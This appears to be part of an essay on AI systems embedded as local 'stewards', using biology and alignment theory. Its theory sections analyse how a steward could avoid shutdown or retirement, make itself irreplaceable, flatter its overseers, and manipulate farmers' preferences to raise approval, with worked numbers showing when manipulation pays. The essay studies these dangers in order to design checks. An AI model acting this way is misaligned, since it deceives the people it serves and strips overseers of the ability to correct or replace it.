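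Mutations keep arising as cells divide, so bodies also need ways to stop cells that no longer cooperate. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) lists five things that cooperative cells do: they limit their division, die when they should, specialise, share resources and maintain their surroundings. A cell that starts dividing out of turn normally triggers its own death, but the machinery for this programmed cell death is inside the cell, where a mutation can disable it. Immune cells add an external check by finding and killing abnormal cells. An expiry date that runs in a steward's own software would have the same weakness as programmed cell death, which is a reason to put the shutdown switch somewhere the steward can't reach.

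Cancer can break down all five kinds of cooperation. Tumour cells divide without limit, resist the signals to die, lose their specialised form, draw blood vessels towards themselves and dissolve the tissue around them. They also evade the immune system. *Immune evasion in cancer* describes tumours that carry molecules which switch off attacking immune cells, and others that interfere with how immune cells recognise them. Some tumours recruit regulatory T cells, which the body uses to suppress immune responses. *Targeting the chemokine-Treg axes in tumor immune evasion* recounts that Curiel and colleagues reported this in ovarian tumours in 2004. Patients with more of these cells in their tumours survived for less time. This resembles feedback capture, because the tumour grows by changing the system that should detect it.

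Even so, the body's defences against cancer work in most animals. Aktipis and colleagues cite more than 9,000 post-mortem examinations, which found cancer in 2.8% of mammals, 2.2% of reptiles and 1.9% of birds. Whales and elephants get less cancer than their number of cells would predict, which suggests that defences improved as larger bodies evolved. Howe and colleagues point out that a tumour normally dies with its host, so each new cancer has to evolve ways around the body's defences from scratch, while the body inherits defences that evolved over many generations. A few cancers survive their host's death by spreading from one dog, Tasmanian devil or clam to another, and these show adaptations for avoiding the host's defences.

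An AI system could resemble these contagious cancers more than an ordinary tumour. If a steward learned to keep complaints down in one valley without fixing their cause, a software update could spread the method to every other valley using the same model.

### Partner choice and sanctions

Relatedness can't explain cooperation between a soybean and a bacterium. Soybeans house soil bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings known as nodules. The plant supplies carbon, and the bacteria fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use. Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, and many strains share one plant. A strain that fixed none could therefore live off a host that its competitors kept healthy.

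A host can limit such cheating by favouring better partners when it forms the relationship, which is called partner choice, or by imposing sanctions once the relationship exists. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* makes the same distinction but calls partner choice "partner selection". The host needs signs of quality to choose a partner and information about results to sanction one.

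In the classic 2003 test of sanctions, *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues made a cooperative strain of bacteria stop cooperating without changing its genes. They replaced the air with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria with no nitrogen to fix. They ran the experiment on whole plants, half root systems and single nodules. The smaller scales help rule out the alternative explanation that a plant starved of nitrogen is simply too weak to feed any bacteria, because if only half of the roots lack nitrogen gas, the other half can still supply the plant.

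At all three scales, bacteria that fixed no nitrogen had about 50% less reproductive success. Measurements suggested that the plant may impose this penalty by reducing the oxygen supply to nodules that don't fix nitrogen. Halving a strain's offspring deters cheating unless the resources the strain saves by not fixing nitrogen would otherwise more than double its offspring.

Later experiments on peas found limits to what a host can detect. In *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, pea plants could not tell a fixing strain from an otherwise identical non-fixing one before nodules formed, so they could not keep the useless strain out. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, gave peas pairs of strains drawn from three: a good fixer, one that fixed at about 30% of that rate and one that fixed nothing. The plants penalised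 the intermediate strain when it was paired with the good fixer, but not when it was paired with the non-fixer. When two strains shared a nodule, the plant penalised the whole nodule.

These limits would apply in the valley too. A council that can't tell a good steward from a bad one in advance can still measure the water that reaches each farm and cut off a steward that fails. But it may tolerate a mediocre steward for years if nobody offers a better one. If three companies' systems run the canal together, the council may be unable to penalise one without penalising the others, even if they did their job.

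### When one partner stops needing the other

Sanctions work only while the partner imposing them has leverage, and it can lose that leverage. *Pathways to Mutualism Breakdown* (Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms, 2006) describes three ways a mutualism can end: the partners die out, one becomes a parasite, or one abandons the other and lives independently. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites this review to support the claim that mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other.

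Plants and the fungi that live in their roots provide the largest test. The fungi supply phosphorus and other nutrients, and most plant lineages have kept them for more than 350 million years. In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues reconstructed the history of the partnership from 3,736 living species and found about 25 complete losses. A loss was stable over evolutionary time only if the plant had a replacement, such as a different root partner or a way of catching insects. Having both the original fungi and an alternative also tended to be unstable.

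This supports the dependence claim but also shows its limit. A partnership can last for a very long time while neither side can replace the other, but a good substitute can end it. For a steward, the substitute might be satellite images that make the farmers' sensor readings unnecessary. The record is also biased, because Werner and colleagues studied living species and so could count only losses that the plants survived. They would have missed any lineage that lost its fungi, found no replacement and died out.

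Strong dependence makes separation less likely but does not rule it out. The review *The evolution of mutualistic dependence* (2020) found evidence that species which depend less on their partners return to independence more often. Yet in *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, laboratory bacteria that needed amino acids from each other evolved independence under stresses that threatened both, because depending on a struggling partner had become a disadvantage.

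Cooperation can also break down quickly. At a research station in Michigan, scientists have fertilised six plots with nitrogen since 1989 and left six neighbouring plots alone. For *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) took soil from all twelve plots after 33 years and used it to introduce bacteria to clover seedlings in a greenhouse. The seedlings received no fertiliser, so they needed good bacterial partners. Those given microbes from the fertilised plots grew 55% less than the others. The clover's preferred bacterium had become about a third as common in the fertilised soil, and a set of genes that makes rhizobia worse partners was more than 28 times as common in the nodules. The two changes contributed roughly equally to the reduced growth.

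Bedwell and colleagues don't know which process in the field caused the decline. Plants with an outside supply of nitrogen may have stopped sanctioning poor partners. Whatever the cause, the supply did lasting damage to the partnership, which harmed the seedlings once the supply was gone. People in a valley that relied on a subsidised steward could similarly let their repair crews and record-keeping decline, and notice only when the subsidy ended.

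### Very unequal partners

Mitochondria, which supply most of a complex cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria. These bacteria and their hosts were unrelated, so a lasting union doesn't require shared descent. But during the merger, most of the bacteria's genes moved to the host's nucleus, which, as Mohseni notes, gave the host control over them. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, adds that offspring get their mitochondria from only one parent, which curbs conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes.

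Sachs, Skophammer and Regus (2011), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis*, compared 14 partnerships between bacteria and larger organisms. Some rhizobia, which can live freely in soil, have abandoned their hosts, as have some of the bacteria that make antibiotics for fungus-growing ants. They found no such breakdown in mitochondria or in other symbionts that pass only from parent to offspring. They also observe that the symbiont is often the only partner that loses its independence. The example of mitochondria therefore suggests that the merger of people and AI that Tang hoped for could be stable, but not that the people inside it would keep any agency.

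Domestication has a similar imbalance. Mohseni, following the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, describes it as a mutualism in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. Maize can't spread its seeds without people, and people decide which plants to sow. Biologists count domestication as a benefit to maize because they measure benefit by reproduction. By the same standard, chickens have benefited greatly from farming, since they vastly outnumber their wild relatives. A stable relationship between people and AI could therefore meet the biological definition of mutualism and still be one that most people would refuse.

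People are now in the farmer's position because they choose which AI models to copy and which to retire, but the comparison does not guarantee that they will keep making those choices.

### Whether more connections bring stability

Even if no single tie is secure, a steward might seem safer if it has many ties to farmers, sensors, councils and other stewards. Ecologists once widely assumed that richer webs of species were more stable. Robert May tested this assumption with a simple model in *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972).

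In the model, S species live together at an equilibrium. Any two of them interact with probability C, called the connectance. The strength of each interaction is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so it may help or harm. Left alone, each species returns to its usual numbers at a rate of 1. The community is stable if every small disturbance dies away, and May found that a large community tends to be stable when

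σ√(SC) < 1.

With 100 species and σ = 0.3, a connectance of 0.1 gives 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, which is below 1, so the community is stable. A connectance of 0.2 gives 0.3 × √20, or 1.34, so it is unstable. The product SC is roughly the number of species that affect each one, so going from 10 partners to 20 is enough to make this community unstable. Each additional link is another path along which a disturbance can travel, return and grow. A community with 20 partners per species would need weaker interactions to be stable, with σ below about 0.22.

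Real communities aren't random, and their structure can affect whether they are stable. May noted that arranging species in separate blocks makes stability more likely. This favours the local-scope claim, since a disturbance in one block can't reach the others. Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2012) that if every interaction is between a predator and its prey, σ√(SC) can rise to about 2.75 before the community becomes unstable. This is because an increase in prey feeds more predators, which bring the prey back down. Under this condition, the example with a connectance of 0.2 is stable.

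Mutualism has the opposite effect in their model. When every interaction helps both sides, the condition for stability becomes σ(S − 1)C√(2/π) < 1. With 100 species, a connectance of 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the left side is about 2.4, so the community is unstable even though a random one with the same number of links would be stable. Partners that help each other also amplify each other's changes. In the valley, reliable water might encourage farmers to plant thirstier crops. They would then need the steward more, and it would draw more from the river. A complaint that makes the steward cut back tends to stabilise the system. The models cover only small disturbances near an equilibrium and don't show whether that equilibrium is a good one. They do undermine the assumption that a web of mutual benefit is stable merely because it is dense.

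### A newcomer that local checks failed to hold

In the savannas of Laikipia, Kenya, ants live in the swollen thorns of the whistling-thorn tree and feed on its nectar. When an elephant starts to eat the tree, the ants swarm and bite it. Bedwell and colleagues mention that invading ants can disrupt the mutualism between African ants and acacias. Kamaru, Palmer and colleagues traced the consequences in *Disruption of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Shapes Interactions Between Lions and Their Primary Prey* (2024).

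The invasive big-headed ant kills the native ants and doesn't defend the trees. Elephants then browse and break the unprotected trees, which opens up the landscape. Lions hunt zebras from cover, and they killed fewer zebras in the more open, invaded areas. The number of lions didn't fall, probably because they switched to hunting buffalo.

The native ants had long lived with elephants and kept them in check, but they did not stop a newcomer that attacked them directly. Monitoring lion numbers alone would not have revealed the problem. Many introduced species die out or do little harm, so this case can't be used to estimate how often such checks fail. It does show that checks effective against familiar threats can fail against a new species.

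### What an AI system shares with these cases

Like rhizobia, an AI system depends on others, in its case for electricity, hardware and data. It also goes through a kind of selection, since developers copy successful models and drop the rest. Sanctions work on rhizobia because cooperative strains leave more descendants in the soil, not because the bacteria foresee a penalty. Retiring bad AI stewards and copying good ones could work the same way, whatever the stewards value, provided people can tell them apart. This is harder when a steward foresees retirement, because it may behave well only where somebody is measuring.

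An AI system doesn't share the fate of the people it serves. A liver cell's genes are passed on only if the animal or its relatives reproduce, but a model that works in a thousand valleys loses little if one of them fails or dismisses it. Dismissal would be a heavier sanction if a water office commissioned an AI steward that existed nowhere else. Even then, the steward wouldn't have a stake in the harvest comparable to a cell's stake in its body.

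Copies of one model share descent with each other, but not with people. In the models of *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, the relatedness of symbionts within a host largely determines how much they cooperate with that host. By analogy, copies of one model that draw on a valley's water might exploit the valley less than competing systems from rival companies would. The analogy holds only if the systems do better when the valley does. Otherwise, their similarity might make it easier for them to act together in ways that harm the valley.

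The pace of change is also very different. Plants and root fungi had hundreds of millions of years to adapt to each other, whereas developers replace AI models within months and a council may need years to change its water rules. A body's defences have had far longer to evolve than any tumour, but in the valley the steward could adapt faster than the checks on it. Unlike evolution, people can design a check before they need it and copy it from one valley to the next. If the steward behaved in a way nobody expected, the council would have to be able to suspend it while people worked out a new check, and the valley would need someone who could still run the gates by hand.

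## Theory: what an agent gains by influencing its own feedback

The power to suspend a steward protects the valley only if the steward doesn't avoid suspension, for example by making itself irreplaceable or sending the council flattering reports. Some theorists have studied whether agents with almost any goal have a reason to gather power and resist shutdown. Others have studied what agents that learn from people's reactions gain by changing those people. Both kinds of research apply to embedded systems, though the research raises much more concern about some designs than others.

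### Power as a means to almost any goal

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave the best-known arguments that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things. An agent that has been switched off can't fetch coffee, make paperclips or share out water, so an agent with any of these goals has a reason to stay on. The usual list of shared aims also includes keeping its goals unchanged and acquiring resources, information and better reasoning. Bostrom calls such aims convergent because achieving them makes an agent more likely to reach a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that many of these aims are forms of power.

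Nothing in this argument depends on whether the agent has an embedded design, so it applies to a steward too.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They take a Markov decision process without a fixed reward function and ask which actions are best under most of the reward functions an agent might have. Suppose an allocator can settle permanently into any of four conditions: retired, running the upper canal, running the lower canal, or running both. It maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so it settles into whichever condition has the highest reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four conditions in 24 ways. Retirement has the highest reward in six of these, and the best policy avoids retirement in the other 18.

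Turner and colleagues define "most" by this shuffling. For any reward function, they count how many rearrangements favour each action. They prove that an agent maximising average reward tends to end up in larger sets of lasting conditions rather than smaller ones. It therefore tends to avoid shutdown, a single state it can never leave.

They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

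where V* is the discounted reward that the best policy earns from s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s already, which the agent can't affect. If each condition's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a retired allocator has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An allocator that can choose freely among the other three conditions has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

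The proofs assume a finite environment that the agent can observe fully, a policy that is exactly optimal, and enough symmetry between the agent's options. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, which is the step that matters most for the people in the valley.

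The theorem can cover an embedded steward if the valley responds to it by a fixed rule. If the council always retires a steward that takes more than its share of the river, taking more leads to retirement, the one condition with no options, and the mathematics favours restraint. This gives the dependence claim some formal support. But the steward has a reason to avoid retirement, and respecting its share is only one way to do that. If it can reach a point where nobody else knows how to work the gates, the council can no longer credibly threaten to retire it, and it has more options than before. The theorem also doesn't settle what happens when a community keeps learning and rewriting its rules, which is what advocates of embedding hope for.

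Tang and Green's kami lets its community switch it off, so it would need one of the less common reward functions under which accepting shutdown is best. The theorem gives designers a reason not to expect such a function by chance, but they may be able to build one in.

### How much power-seeking predicts

Tarsney drops the assumption that the agent collects rewards over time. Instead, the agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes, and it maximises expected utility over those outcomes. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals makes three assumptions: that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent prefers, that no set of preferences is impossible, and that the agent prefers at least one outcome to another. The agent's power is the range of probabilities it can give to the outcomes.

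Suppose one option lets an agent do everything another option does and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with unknown goals is then more likely to choose the first option. If that option expands what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would take at least a small risk to get it.

The prediction can fail when options involve trade-offs, as most real choices do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, gets 1/3 from A and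 1/2 from B. The option an unknown agent will probably choose therefore depends on which type is more common. Tarsney concludes that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

The prediction is much stronger when near-absolute power is within reach, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any goal. It is weaker in what Tarsney calls a "complex multipolar world", where nobody can expect total control and seeking power carries risks and closes off other options. An embedded steward could be in the second situation if the council, the farmers and rival systems all held comparable power. Then we could infer little from convergence about how the steward would behave, which is some reassurance but not a reason to trust it. The same reassurance would apply to an external optimiser surrounded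 by equally strong parties, because it comes from the balance of power.

Agents can sometimes have power over the same outcome without competing for it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each of them has complete power over the order. But in a valley short of water, more for one farm usually means less for another.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but separates this from two stronger claims: that many agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI system might have similar scruples.

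According to Thorstad, the theorems don't establish the catastrophic claim. Shutdown avoidance explains why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that the agent would try. The result also depends on how the model represents shutdown. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

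Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged reward functions reveal little about the ones training will produce. For example, someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 did not avoid the reverse values by luck. This is a serious problem for using the theorems to forecast, and Turner and colleagues partly concede it when they note that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and reports that it refused. That answer is evidence that the model recognises the moral problem when asked, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do after long training to earn approval.

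Despite these objections, a steward has a reason to prevent its retirement if it has a lasting goal that retirement would frustrate and can prevent retirement with little effort or risk. Finding out how often training produces such goals requires experiments.

### When the system can change the people it serves

If the water office trains its steward to earn approval, the office has chosen the objective, and anyone can check whether influencing the farmers would increase that approval. Assessing the risk of feedback capture therefore doesn't require guessing an unknown agent's goals.

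In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a dynamic-reward Markov decision process to model reward functions that an AI system can change. It has the usual states S and actions A, plus a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how a person judges the system, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state. Because θ′ can depend on the action a, the system can change the standard by which the person judges it.

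Suppose honest service from the steward earns an approval of 0.6 per step. The steward could instead reshape what the farmers want, for example by persuading them that a low river is normal. This irritates the farmers, who give the steward 0.5 in the first step, but once persuaded they give it 0.9 in every later step. Over one step, honest service earns more total approval, 0.6 compared with 0.5. Over two steps it earns less, 1.2 compared with 1.4, and over three steps the totals are 1.8 and 2.3.

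If the steward looks ahead without limit but discounts each later step by a factor of γ, it loses 0.1 now by reshaping and gains 0.3 in each later step. The later gains are worth 0.3γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 0.1 whenever γ is above 0.25, so reshaping benefits the steward even if it isn't very patient. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where influence is permanent and the system's objective is the sum of each moment's approval. If the average reward after influencing someone is higher than the best available without doing so, every optimal policy influences that person over a long enough horizon.

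Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define success, and summing the approval people give at each moment is only one of them. To apply these definitions to the valley, suppose farmers with their original views would always rate the persuasive service at 0.5 and the honest service at 0.6, while persuaded farmers rate them at 0.9 and 0.4. Suppose also that the honest service doesn't change farmers' views, so it can stand in for Carroll and colleagues' baseline of doing nothing.

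| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Better policy over three steps | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Persuasion, 2.3 to 1.8 | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Persuasion, 2.7 to 1.8 | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Honesty, 1.8 to 1.5 | Locks in early views, and can still change people |
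| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Honesty, 1.8 to 1.5 | Gives up on helping people improve their views, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with any influence on their views forbidden | Honesty | Also forbids helpful influence, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Honesty, 0.6 to 0.5 at each step | Still rewards quick tricks, and plans badly |
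| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Designers must decide which version is right, and the system can still change people |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each of which must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Honesty | Leaves only inaction when the versions disagree enough |

Final reward is the most permissive of the eight. Even over a single step, it favours persuasion by 0.9 to 0.6, because the farmers judge everything, including the persuasion, after they have been persuaded. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. A model trained this way may gain by flattering its raters or hiding information from them.

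Initial reward can still favor persuasion, even though it seems to remove the motive by ignoring later opinions. Suppose an earlier system had won the farmers over before the water office recorded their preferences. Persuasion would then score higher, by 2.7 to 1.2, and the new steward would keep them persuaded even if some began to have doubts. Pursuing people's first wishes can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it won't make him happy. An AI assistant that serves this ambition encourages him into a life he comes to hate, then keeps him there because the original Derek would have wanted it. Natural-shifts reward fails in the same case, and so does privileged reward if the designers choose the young Derek's view.

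The cautious notions fail in the opposite way, by forbidding too much. A steward that teaches farmers to read a flow gauge changes what they believe and what they will complain about, so the constrained version forbids the lessons. Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, would permit them if every version of the farmers rated them at least as highly as inaction, but would forbid them if even one version preferred not to know how low the river was.

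Each of these small invented cases shows only that a notion can fail, so one that fails for Derek might still work well enough for canal gates. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which past or future self to obey.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

A system may have an incentive and not act on it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system changes the data it later receives. This isn't always bad. A collision alarm that works well changes its later data by making crashes rarer, as its designers wanted. A news recommender can also improve its results by driving away readers with unpredictable tastes, but nobody wanted it to improve them that way.

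Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the system's score, and revealed if the learning method would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. They built a test from a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. They set the discount factor to zero, so only the present round should count and the agent should defect, which it almost always did with ordinary training.

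They then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many populations learned to cooperate, although each learner still trained only on its immediate reward. Learners that happened to cooperate were receiving the benefits when the method compared scores, so it copied them. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but its emergence showed that selection had revealed an incentive to invest in future feedback.

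Another learning method, Q-learning, sometimes failed without copying. In three of the five runs shown, it settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time. When an agent that tends to repeat its actions cooperates, it has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it wrongly credits the current action with the reward from the earlier one. A discount factor of zero therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

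Krueger and colleagues' result shows how retiring bad stewards and copying good ones, a sanction that looked useful in the biological comparison, could go wrong. Suppose a hundred valleys use short-sighted stewards, and a few of these happen to persuade farmers that the river is fine. After twelve monthly steps, an honest steward has an average approval of 0.6 and a persuasive one has about 0.87. If the water offices copy the stewards with the highest approval, they will spread persuasion even though no steward planned it.

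Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. With a few exceptions, this brought cooperation in their tests down to near the ordinary level. It did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. Context swapping is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a local steward, because it moves a system away from the people it has influenced, whereas advocates want a steward to stay in one place and get to know it.

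Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe how a recommender could gain from changing its users' opinions. Its recommendations affect those opinions, which affect later clicks, which determine its reward. User tampering is learnable if the system can raise its expected reward by influencing opinions in this way. The system exploits it if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change anyone's opinions. A water office could run the same comparison by training its steward twice in simulation, once with farmers whose views can change and once with farmers whose views can't.

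They tested the idea with simulated users, each of whom received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. They assumed that seeing the other side's articles made users more likely to click on their own side's, an effect that some studies of social media have reported. With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their views. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked but which made them more partisan, and spent the second half showing them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on centrists, whose opinions its choices couldn't shift.

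A crude policy with no such strategy earned similar total rewards, but repeated training kept producing the polarising one. So training may not find a good harmless policy even when one exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows that a learner can discover and use such an effect, but not how large it is among real users.

### What the remedies cost

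With a horizon of one step, the steward in the approval example serves farmers honestly. But it can't carry out plans that take several steps, which rules out both slow manipulation and saving water for a dry summer. It also doesn't account for delayed harm. Suppose an exaggerated warning gets 0.7 approval today because farmers feel well informed, but only 0.3 tomorrow when they discover the exaggeration. The one-step steward exaggerates, since honesty would get only 0.6 today. A steward that looks two steps ahead stays honest, because exaggerating gets a total of 1.0 over the two days and honesty gets 1.2. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this kind of clickbait.

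If the steward's feedback comes from people it can't influence, persuasion has no advantage over any horizon. For example, if auditors outside the valley keep rating honest service at 0.6 and persuasion at 0.5, honest service earns 1.8 over three steps and persuasion earns 1.5. But outsiders don't know which fields are dry or what the farmers care about, and the feedback claim was that embedding would supply that knowledge.

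If a council mixed the two sources and gave its independent audit half the weight, persuasion would still score higher than honesty. Let w be the weight on the auditors' ratings and 1 − w the weight on the farmers'. Over three steps, persuasion scores 2.3 − 0.8w and honesty scores 1.8, so honesty scores higher only if w is above 0.625. Over a very long horizon, persuasion scores 0.9 − 0.4w per step and honesty scores 0.6, so w has to be above 0.75.

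Designers could instead reward the steward according to a fixed model of what farmers want, so that changing the farmers would not increase its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this for recommenders and find it more promising than other remedies borrowed from research on reward tampering, in which an agent alters its own reward function. Some of those remedies require that people's hidden opinions have no effect on the data the system receives next, but a recommender learns what people like from that effect. A fixed model, however, goes out of date. If farmers switch from rice to vegetables, the steward keeps watering for rice until someone updates the model, and updating it from farmers' recent behaviour would again let the steward gain by influencing them. Even without a reward for influence, a system can still change people incidentally, as Krueger and colleagues note.

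Designers can penalise influence directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose specifying which preference changes designers trust, such as those that would happen without the recommender, and penalising departures from them. They compare users' actual engagement with the engagement users would have given the same content if their preferences had changed only in a trusted way. In the approval example, the difference is 0 in the first step and 0.4 in each of the next two, a total of 0.8. Subtracting the full 0.8 reduces persuasion's score from 2.3 to 1.5, below honesty's 1.8.

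In their simulations, recommenders with such a penalty avoided manipulation and still generated engagement, while even a short-sighted recommender without one made users' preferences more alike. But no list of trusted changes is complete, so the penalty also falls on harmless or useful changes that the list omits. Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Carroll and colleagues approximate the absence of a recommender by simulating random recommendations, but a valley has no obvious equivalent, because somebody has to run the canal and will affect what farmers think.

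### Which embedded designs widen the incentive

An external optimiser that maximises tonnes of grain gains nothing directly from changing farmers' opinions, because their approval isn't part of its score. It does other damage, and it has a reason to influence anyone who could switch it off. A steward that trains continuously on the same farmers' approval, plans over many seasons and stays in the valley has a broader incentive. It can also raise its score by influencing the farmers, and it has time to do so and keeps the benefits. This design is uncomfortably close to the responsive local system that advocates describe. The incentive grows if the steward is also the farmers' main source of information about the river.

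Short licences help less if the council renews them based on popularity. A steward that values renewal has a reason to plan beyond its six weeks, and even one that doesn't may have been chosen because its predecessors were popular. A fixed expiry date removes the incentive to plan for renewal, but popularity is still selected for if the replacement is a copy of the steward with the best ratings.

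The steward has less to gain from influencing feedback that is used to correct it but not to score it. Farmers' complaints could go to council staff, who change the gates or lower the caps, while the steward trains on measurements from gauges it can't touch. It then gets no direct reward for pleasing people. But a steward with a lasting goal still has an instrumental reason to discourage complaints that could lead the council to change that goal or retire the steward. That reason is weaker if the steward plans only a short way ahead, and acting on it is harder if several people can run the canal without the steward.

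Such a council can use both informed locals and independent outsiders. It can ask farmers for facts that someone else can check, such as which fields were dry on Tuesday, and leave the scoring to people who never deal with the steward. This works for water levels but less well for judging whether the valley is sharing its water fairly, because only the people who live there can settle that, and the steward can influence them.

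## Models of mutual dependence between humans and AI

A steward that can sway the farmers' opinions may still have to treat them well if it can't run the canal without them. This dependence claim is appealing partly because it doesn't require anyone to give the steward good values. Two models from November 2026 express the claim mathematically. In Mohseni's model, people and AI bargain over resources. In Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI systems compete to multiply, while people choose which ones to rescue after a failure. In both models, dependence can protect people, but only under conditions that become harder to meet as AI systems learn to do without people.

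### What an AI would give up for people's help

Mohseni's model divides one unit of resources between people, who get a share x, and AI, which gets 1 − x. People's payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. The AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, as long as people get at least x̄, the share that sustains the human labour and institutions it depends on. Below x̄, the AI produces only a fraction θ of that amount. θ therefore measures the AI's independence, ranging from 0, where it produces nothing without people, to 1, where it loses no output without them. The AI's payoff is a weighted average, with weight α on the human payoff and 1 − α on its output. Mohseni calls α the AI's alignment, and treats both sides' preferences as summaries of what they reliably do.

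The model compares the bargain with what people had before AI and with what they would have if bargaining failed, which can be worse. If the farmers fall out with their steward after ten years, they don't get the old canal back, because the repair crews have gone and the steward may hold on to the pumps. In the model, people lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI payoff if bargaining fails. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have after a failure, so an agreement that both sides prefer to a fight can still leave people worse off than if AI had never arrived, in which case it would not be mutualism.

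Take an AI that doesn't care about people at all, so that α = 0. Alone, with all the resources, it produces κθ. With people's help it produces κ(1 − x), so it gains only if x is below 1 − θ. People, for their part, need more than x_h, the share that restores their pre-AI payoff. Before AI they had everything (x = 1) at a productivity of 1, which gives a payoff of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Setting 1 − e^(−sx) equal to that gives x_h = 1/s. A share that suits both sides therefore exists only if

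θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

With s = 5 and x̄ = 0.1, x_h is 0.2 and the limit on θ is 0.8. If θ is 0.7, any share between 0.2 and 0.3 leaves both people and the AI better off than they would be apart. If θ is 0.85, no share does, because the AI would give up at most 0.15 and people need more than 0.2.

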